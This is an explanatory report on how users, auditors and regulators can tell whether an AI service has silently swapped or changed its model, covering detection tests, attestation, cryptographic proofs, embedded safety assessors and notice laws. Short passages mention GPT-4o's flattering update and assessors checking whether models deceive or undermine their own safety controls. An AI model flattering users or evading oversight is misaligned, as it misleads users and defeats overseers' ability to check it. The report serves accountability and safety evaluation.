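Several tests target resellers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions its researchers tried across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 control comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the service for random numbers or strings, because models produce characteristic patterns when asked for random output. Their method, IRIS, also estimates what fraction of requests goes to another model.

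These results depend heavily on the service keeping the settings the tester expects. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran six tests on services for coding agents, where the company may change the reasoning mode or system prompt without changing the model. All six wrongly flagged honest services in some configurations. The MMD test, the rank test and IRIS flagged every honest service that had reasoning switched off. KBF flagged 67.5% of honest services in one standard reasoning mode. AgentProv, which had looked robust to system prompts, flagged 20% even in the default configuration.

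Collecting more answers can make false accusations more common, because a harmless change of settings produces a real difference in behavior, and a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the default configuration alone, false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as they quadrupled the number of tasks.

CertClaim therefore begins with a list of every configuration the company may use. The tester measures the real model in each one, combining several kinds of evidence, and obtains a p-value for each configuration. It rejects the claim only if

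max p ≤ 0.05,

that is, only if no permitted configuration can explain the results. In 18 experimental settings the false-accusation rate was never clearly above 5%. The average AUC, the chance that a substitute looks more suspicious than an honest service, was 0.992, and no earlier test averaged above 0.77. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 it was 1.000. CertClaim still missed many blends of Devstral, an open coding model, with its own predecessor.

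The test is limited by the tester's list of honest settings. A company that uses an honest setting missing from the list could still fail, and the tester has to pay to measure each configuration in advance. A published list of permitted settings would help, but few companies have a reason to provide one.

### One token an hour

A change test is easier because it only compares a service with itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens (5 to 20 of them in this study), which carry far more information than the token itself.

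The test averages each token's log probability over the old requests, a, and over the new ones, b. If the answers include m different tokens, the statistic is

S = (1/m) Σ |a − b|.

Suppose the log probabilities of two tokens averaged −0.5 and −1.5 last week and average −0.7 and −1.2 today. The average absolute change, S, is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, and the first token's probability has dropped from 61% to 50%. A tester who saw only the tokens would need about 300 answers from each week to have a good chance of noticing this drop, while a few log probabilities may be enough if they do not fluctuate much.

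In trials on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Its average AUC across all kinds of change was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with the MMD test.

It was worse at detecting low-rank fine-tuning, the kind of small add-on that Anthropic listed among its possible methods for limiting Fable 5. After one training step, such an add-on had changed one model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

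The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They probably missed some small changes, because they counted only shifts that had S above 1.0 and were far outside the endpoint's normal fluctuation. The shift in the example would not have counted.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each hosting company decides how to run these models, so their behavior can change even though anyone can download the original weights. The test found one suspected change at xAI, in Grok 4, and none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The OpenAI result is consistent with Ted Sanders's statement that the company does not silently change its API models, though the test covered only models that return log probabilities.

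Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies what had happened. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test cannot identify the cause either, because it responds to new chips and software as well as new weights. In one case, at a company called Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

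### Prompts on a knife edge

Most APIs do not return log probabilities, but Chauvin and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that the output text alone can be nearly as informative if the tester picks the right prompts. Their method, B3IT, looks for "border inputs," prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

At very low temperature, the model nearly always picks the token with the higher score, however small its lead. Suppose two tokens are tied, so each appears half the time, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a reply that used to vary between two words is now almost always the same.

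The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different replies. Three tries reveal an exact two-way tie 75% of the time. Rounding and small fluctuations in the hardware make exact ties common enough for the method to work, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, some of which required extra reasoning tokens for each request.

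The tester then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later check takes three new replies per input. The statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token, averaged over the inputs. If an input's baseline is split evenly between two tokens and all three new replies are the same one, the distance for that input is 0.5. If the model has not changed, this happens by chance a quarter of the time for one such input and about once in 1,000 checks for all five.

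At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with B3IT cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.90. The best competing text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 live endpoints found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on January 29. The match confirms that the test can find real changes, though the changes it finds may include ones the company has announced.

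A change may remove the old ties, so the tester may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. Its method accumulates evidence over time and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough.

The five main methods differ considerably in what they require.

| Method | Type | What the tester needs | Requests to the service per check |
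|---|---|---|---|
| Rank test | Identity | Model weights, matching settings | 100 |
| API-TAIL | Identity | Model weights, a list of plausible settings | 200 |
| AgentProv | Identity | Model weights or a trusted API; a service that can call tools | 1,000 |
| Log probability tracking | Change | Log probabilities, earlier measurements | 1 an hour, compared over 24-hour windows |
| B3IT | Change | Control of temperature, earlier measurements | 15 |

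### The arithmetic of rare routing

All of these tests work best when a change affects every request. Suppose instead that it affects a random share q. The chance that a tester who sends n requests will meet at least one affected answer is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to earlier cases.

| Case | Share of requests | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 misrouting, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
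| Claude Sonnet 4 misrouting, early August 2025 | 0.8% | 373 |
| The same fault on Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's estimate | 0.03% | About 10,000 |

A tester can receive affected answers and still not detect the change. Someone who sent 10,000 random requests to Fable 5 in its first days would have received about three weakened answers, all unmarked. In API-TAIL's trials, a 5% substitution put about ten answers from another model into a batch of 200, and the test still usually missed the substitutes closest to the original. In the worst hour of the misrouting, only two or three of B3IT's 15 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, probably too few to raise an alarm.

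The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of being affected. Sticky routing violates this assumption, because it might send all 18 messages in one conversation to the same server. A tester would do better to open 18 separate conversations.

The assumption fails completely when the subject of a request triggers the change. If Fable 5's hidden limits had applied to requests at random, someone who sent the letter "x" every hour for a year would have had a 93% chance of encountering one. But "x" has nothing to do with building language models, so the real chance was presumably close to zero, and even a million requests would not have raised it. Prompts about the right subject could require far fewer attempts. If the software altered 10% of requests about training models, sending 29 such requests would give a 95% chance of encountering at least one change. The tester would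 first need a reason to suspect that subject, which Anthropic's own system card could provide in this case.

### What these tests cannot reach

Identical requests can produce different results on unchanged weights, so some uncertainty remains even with an honest company and an ideal prompt. A model's calculations vary slightly with the chips it runs on and the other requests it processes at the same time. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, using the setting that always picks the most likely token, and compared the answers with those from the same models running on the researchers' own machines. No service's full set of answers matched exactly. Any test therefore needs a margin for random variation, and it will miss changes smaller than that margin.

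Log probabilities would narrow the margin, but companies decide whether to provide them. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached in 2025, only 23% provided them, and Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. Companies can also restrict access later. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own API. This ruled out one-token tests on OpenRouter.

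The largest gap in outside testing is in apps. Someone can save answers from ChatGPT or Claude and repeat the questions later, but usually cannot set the temperature or see log probabilities, and the app may add memories or new instructions in between. Testing the API is a poor substitute, as the Claude Code faults of 2026 showed. Testers also cannot be sure which API model to compare with the app. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the seven companies it examined with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

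Changes aimed at certain users are also hard to find. A tester with one account may miss an A/B test on other accounts or a routing rule for another subscription. Many people could run the same test and pool their results, but they would need to record their subscription, region and settings to explain any differences. A provider could also treat audit queries differently from ordinary ones, so a passed test is weaker evidence against deliberate deception than against a mistake.

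Contracts are also an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of service of six of nine model developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a rule, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

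## What a provider can prove and what outside assessors can see

Unlike outside testers, the provider has access to its own weights, software and logs. It could attach evidence from these to each answer or let independent assessors inspect them.

### From a name to a proof

The table orders the technical evidence from weak to strong.

| Evidence | What it rules out | Whom the user must still trust |
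|---|---|---|
| Model name in the interface | Almost nothing | The provider, for everything |
| Model field or fingerprint in the API response | Switches that the provider's system records correctly | The provider, to record the right value |
| Signed record | Tampering on the way to the user, and later denial by the provider | The provider, to sign a true statement |
| Recomputation of sampled answers | Substitutions common enough to turn up in the sample | Whoever holds the reference weights |
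| Attestation by secure hardware | Different weights or software on the attested machine | The chip maker, and whoever inspects the software |
| Cryptographic proof | Proved answers that did not come from the committed weights | The proof software, and whoever links the commitment to the advertised model |

A model field exposed the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests in February 2026. An API can also return a fingerprint, a short code that changes when the provider changes the configuration behind the model. The provider can withdraw such information at any time. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted an API option after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's scores for every possible token.

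The full scores would have made a good fingerprint. A model calculates them from a much shorter list of d internal numbers, h, by multiplying it by a fixed grid of weights, W:

scores = Wh.

A model might have 128,000 possible tokens but only 4,096 internal numbers. Its lists of token scores would then span at most 4,096 dimensions, whatever the prompts, and an outsider could measure that space and check later whether it had changed. Cai and colleagues suggest that this could expose substituted models, fine-tuning and hidden system prompts. Including system prompts seems too optimistic, since a new prompt changes the internal numbers (h) but not the matrix that converts them into scores (W). The method also requires the full scores, which no well-known service provides.

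To create a signed record, the provider computes a hash of the prompt, answer, model identifier and time. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. The provider then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing takes little computation and would defend against dishonest resellers, because a company selling a small open model as GPT-5 could not forge OpenAI's signature. OpenAI could still sign a false statement, but the customer would have lasting evidence of it.

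Signed records would also make recomputation more useful. An auditor with the reference weights could choose records at random and run the same text through the reference model. The provider could not give these requests special treatment, because it would have answered them before the auditor chose them.

The auditor could check the answers without regenerating them, because one pass through the model gives the probability of every token. If the provider had also recorded the random number behind each draw, the auditor could check the draw too. With the probabilities from the lease example, random numbers up to 0.90 give "consent," those from 0.90 to 0.96 give "agree," and the rest give "refuse," so a recorded number of 0.93 must produce "agree." If the first boundary came out at 0.901 on the auditor's chips, the results would differ in only one of every 1,000 draws on average, so frequent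 mismatches would point to a different model or configuration.

The auditor would have to allow for a few mismatches. Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities from the same model across different serving software and two kinds of Nvidia chip, and found small differences even in a controlled setting. For closed models, only the developer or an auditor it chooses could rerun the computation.

### How attestation works

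Attestation moves much of the user's trust from the provider to the chip maker. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps a program and its memory out of reach of the machine's owner. Cai and colleagues explain how to run a language model in one:

1. The main processor starts a virtual machine whose memory the provider cannot read or alter. It then opens a protected channel to the graphics chip that runs the model.
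2. The processor measures the software by hashing the core of the operating system and its startup files and settings. One of those startup files contains a program that checks the disk, which extends the measurement to everything else the machine loads.
3. The inference program, which runs the model, hashes the weights and checks that they match the hash expected for that model name.
4. The program creates a pair of keys, so that the user can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
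5. The hardware signs a report of the measurement. The user checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the published value.

The inference program has to be open source so that outsiders can inspect the software the measurement identifies, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can compute the right hash for an open model. For a closed model, the published hash shows only that the name still refers to the same file, so someone who tested the model would have to confirm that this file is the one described in the system card.

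Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. When the chip handled one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, less than 3%, although the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They consider output under load most important to providers, which serve many customers at once and charge by the token.

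These figures are encouraging, but they are for a small model on a single chip. For Claude, Anthropic would need attestation that worked on all three kinds of chip it uses and protected the connections between dozens of chips. Cai and colleagues saw adoption as the main obstacle. Providers would need suitable hardware and would have to open their inference software to inspection and choose to offer the reports.

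### Proofs without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof does not depend on the chip maker, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still considered such proofs very computationally demanding for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that uses zkSNARKs. These short proofs show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and can then prove that a response came from those weights.

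Checking such a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Language models spend most of their computing on multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies grid A by grid B and reports the result as C. A checker can then pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

The two sides always match if C is correct, and they almost never match if C is wrong and the numbers in r come from a large enough range. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying A by B takes a trillion small multiplications, while the check takes 300 million. zkSNARKs build on random checks of this general kind and add cryptography that hides the weights.

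Producing the proof is the step that takes the most computing. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens per second on one H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If each proof takes that much more computing than the answer itself, few companies would prove every chat message. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to the total computing. The customer would have to choose which answer to check after receiving it, because otherwise the provider could behave well only when it expected a check.

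A single affected answer in the sample is enough to expose a substitution, because the provider cannot produce a valid proof for it.

Anthropic released FlashProve's code as a prototype, and Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes the work as "intermediate progress." Anthropic says proofs could address risks such as substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker.

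### Attested weights behind an unattested router

Suppose a service attests the weights and inference program of its large model, but not its router or system prompt. The tenant asks about keeping a dog, and the app shows a check mark next to the model's name. The mark means that a machine somewhere is running the right weights, but the router may have sent the tenant's question elsewhere.

The service could fix this by attaching a report to each answer, so that an answer from an unattested model would arrive without one. If it also attested its small model, answers from both models would have valid reports, and the tenant's app would have to check which model each report named.

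Even when the large model answers, it works from text the app has assembled. If a new system prompt makes the model leave out clause 22, the report is still valid. FlashProve's proofs have the same limit if they cover only the step from the assembled text to the answer.

Applied to earlier incidents, attested weights would have exposed only some of the changes.

| Change | Would attested weights have exposed it? | What else the service would need to attest |
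|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | Yes, through a new hash | Nothing, though the hash would not have revealed the flattery |
| Grok's "white genocide" instruction, May 2025 | No | The system prompt |
| GPT-5's adjusted decision boundary, August 2025 | No | The router |
| Claude's missing top token, August 2025 | No | The sampling software, though its measurement would have shown a new version and not a fault |
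| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | No | The program that assembles the conversation |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Only if they altered the hashed weights | The prompt, any steering software and any add-on weights |

The Fable 5 row depends on how the service loads its files. If an add-on is in a second file, it changes the model's behavior without changing the hash of the original weights.

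A service could attest its system prompt by including the prompt's hash in the report. But prompts often contain the date or a user's saved memories, so the hash would vary by day or by user. It would be more practical to publish a template and attest the program that fills it in.

A router is harder to attest if the company keeps retraining it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's. Each new version has a new hash, so if the router were updated every hour, an honest service would fail any check against last week's hash. The company could publish every hash in a dated log, which would let users establish which version handled a message. They still would not know how much the router had changed, because altering one number changes the hash as completely as retraining the whole router.

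The company could instead attest the program that retrains the router. That would keep the procedure fixed, but the resulting router would still depend on the data users generate. Updating the router once a week would cut the number of values to 52 a year and give someone time to test each version, but the company would be slower to correct the router's mistakes.

### METR's access to Anthropic

A person inside the company can read a prompt or ask why a router changed, which someone with only a hash cannot do. Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, a safety organization that studies whether models deceive their developers, objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)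 that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over a single month.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on October 15. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR does not accept donations from AI companies or their employees.

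Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that the categories include customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic said that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

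*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge, which gives the evaluators three tasks: checking that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and training. Because the access is ongoing, METR could investigate a change to a released model. Fable 5's hidden limits might have counted as a question about commitments. A lower default effort setting or a 25-word limit fits these tasks less well, and the pledge does not promise customers a review of every update.

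Gyges doubts that METR can act as a check at all, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The ban on company money addresses part of this objection, but not the revocable access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would matter especially for updates, because an assessor has to ask the same questions before and after each update.

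### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-like access in September. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use." That is a different subject from changes to products already on sale.

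The individual assignments follow the same pattern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to learn whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or their successors'. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to assess the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

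Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 13, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. The review starts in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI must approve the staff, and it pays for computing but not for the work.

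Between May and November, OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot about once every six weeks, so a team on site for six weeks might see one such move, if it were looking for it, and none of the later ones. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These restrictions limit only what the public sees. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI, receives an unredacted version.

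Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is.

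OpenAI's protocol also provides for disclosure periods before publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company had listed time to fix findings before publication among its principles for outside assessment. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But with an update like the flattering GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, even a short delay could keep users from learning of the problem until it was over.

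Safety researchers complained that the program fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the pilots as voluntary work with credible partners, and thought they might satisfy a separate commitment companies had made to the White House.

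On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a dispute over the scope of Apollo's assignment. OpenAI had said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Such a narrow scope would not let Apollo see the prompts and routers that ChatGPT's users depend on.

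## Legal duties to give notice of a change

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to tell each user when the model behind a name changes. Both laws focus on severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and most of the information they require goes to a regulator or onto a company's website. Consumer law is closer to what a subscriber needs, but no known ruling applies it to a company switching language models.

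### What is in force

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since August 2, 2025. The power to fine companies that break them began a year later, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The amendment did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Providers still have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

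Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have also had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A chatbot can meet this requirement without naming the model.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

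| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a duty | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Relevant changes to a model's documentation; for the riskiest models, changes that undermine the risk assessment | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public |
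| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public |
| EU Directive 2019/770 | In force | A change to a digital service during the contract | The consumer |
| UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 | In force | No specific duty to announce a change; the modified product must still meet quality standards | Nobody in particular |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | No general duty to announce a change; misleading statements and omissions are illegal | Nobody in particular |

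### The same model for life

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as the same model from its large pre-training run onward, whatever its provider does to it before or after release. This definition is much broader than the one engineers would normally use, which treats a retrained model as a different model because its weights differ. The Commission chose the broader definition because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

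GPT-4o would therefore count as one model through all the updates made after its pre-training. Products with different names could also be one model in law if they came from the same pre-training run, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share their weights.

The broad definition helps regulators because a provider cannot drop its duties by calling an update minor. It must keep the documentation current and, for the riskiest models, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model exists. But the definition also means that an update never triggers the duties that come with a new model. If a company first sold a model in July 2025 and retrained it in 2026, it would apparently keep the 2027 deadline. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

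The rule is stricter for companies that modify someone else's model. They become providers themselves if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this threshold does not apply to the original provider, which could use the same amount of computing on an update and the result would still count as the same model.

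### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

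Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company documents each model, lists its publicly available versions and updates the documents when a version changes. It keeps the old documents for ten years after the model's release. Businesses that build on the model receive part of this information and can request more, which the company normally provides within 14 days. The AI Office receives its part only if it asks. A person who subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude is not building on the model, so they have no right to either part.

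The documentation form also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. For a downloadable model, this could be a hash. For an online service, the suggested evidence is the web address customers use to reach the model, which can stay the same even if the model changes. The entry is marked for the authorities, not for the businesses that use the model.

Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Before release, the provider gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the provider to update the report if it has reason to think something has "materially undermined" that explanation. Possible causes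 include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how products use the model.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The AI Office then gets the new report within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts a delay. The report must include a dated changelog of what was revised and why. The changelog would be more useful to a researcher than most release notes, but the public is entitled only to a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The provider can also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

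These rules are designed to detect models that become more dangerous. If an update made a model worse at reading leases but no riskier, a tenant using it would notice, but the AI Office would probably not hear about it until the next routine report. Providers must submit these reports at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due in less than a month.

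The flattering GPT-4o update, which predates these rules, would have been a harder case. The Code lists public mental health as a possible area of systemic risk, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. But OpenAI had expected only a subtle change, so it might have seen no reason to revise its report in advance. After discovering the problem, it would have had a "reasonable amount of time" to revise the report. It withdrew the update within days, so the AI Office might have received the revised report after OpenAI had restored the old model.

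### Whether a new prompt or router counts

Under the EU rules, neither a new system prompt nor a new router creates a new model, but both can still matter. The safety chapter requires the Model Report to include the system prompt and the company's specification of how the model should behave. A later edit does not by itself require an immediate update to the report, but it would if it changed the model's tendencies enough to undermine the risk assessment.

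An edit like the one that made Grok bring up "white genocide" might qualify, since the Code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. However, the duty to report before release covers deliberate changes, and xAI blamed an employee acting without permission. A regulator would first have to decide whether the employee's intention is enough to make the change deliberate, or whether the company must have intended it.

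The safety chapter covers routers less directly because it applies to models, not the systems built around them. It tells companies to consider those systems when they assess risk. Companies must also keep a detailed description of how each model fits into products and how the software components connect, and the AI Office can request it. OpenAI would therefore have to be able to explain ChatGPT's router to the AI Office, but it would not have to report every adjustment. A change that sent many more dangerous requests to a model with weaker safeguards could require an updated Model Report, though the Code sets no percentage threshold for this.

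### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The RAISE Act has nearly the same rule. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Neither law covers a model trained with less compute, however capable it is, and outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used.

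Neither law sets a numerical test for a substantial modification. Instead, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as a duty to explain when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures." Wilson Sonsini describes a similar requirement in California's law. A company therefore has considerable freedom to set the threshold for its own reports, at least until a regulator or court objects.

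New York may eventually clarify any legal duty to give notice of a change. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act.

On the most natural reading, a new system prompt or router does not count in either state, because the laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and a prompt or router does not change the trained model. A lawyer could argue that "version" includes a model with new instructions or safeguards, especially if the developer's own framework used the word that way. Nobody has tested this argument in court.

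Even when an update counts, the report may not tell users much. ZwillGen lists its basic contents, including the release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. Most of these entries would have been the same for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as for the March version. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but these would not normally cover flattery.

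California is stricter about changes to the safety framework itself. A developer that makes a "material modification" to it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days (DLA Piper, 2025). The law does not define "material modification" either. However, a developer may not have to explain a product change that leaves the framework as it is.

The RAISE Act also excludes companies that only host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A reseller that secretly replaced GPT-5 with a small open model would not violate the act, though it could well be committing fraud.

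### Consumer law in Europe

EU Directive 2019/770 covers consumers who pay for digital services, as well as many who provide personal data instead of money. A provider must keep the service "in conformity", meaning that it matches the contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect, including from the provider's public statements. Article 19 lets the provider change a continuing service beyond what conformity requires, on four conditions:

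1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The provider informs the consumer in a clear and comprehensible way.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the provider also gives reasonable advance notice of the change and of the right to end the contract.

The advance notice must be on a "durable medium", which the directive defines as one that stores information addressed personally to the recipient and reproduces it unchanged. An email would normally qualify. A page of release notes probably would not, because it is not addressed personally to the recipient and the company can edit it later. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced most of their changes on such pages.

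Consumers can cancel without charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change itself, whichever is later, and get back any advance payment for the remaining period. Read literally, the 30 days do not start until the consumer has been told, so a company that hides a change is exposed to cancellations for longer. OpenAI cut thinking time in ChatGPT on January 10, 2026, and explained the cut in a release note on February 4. If the harm was more than minor and the note counted as information received that day, a subscriber in the EU could have cancelled until March 6. If the note didn't count, the period might never have started.

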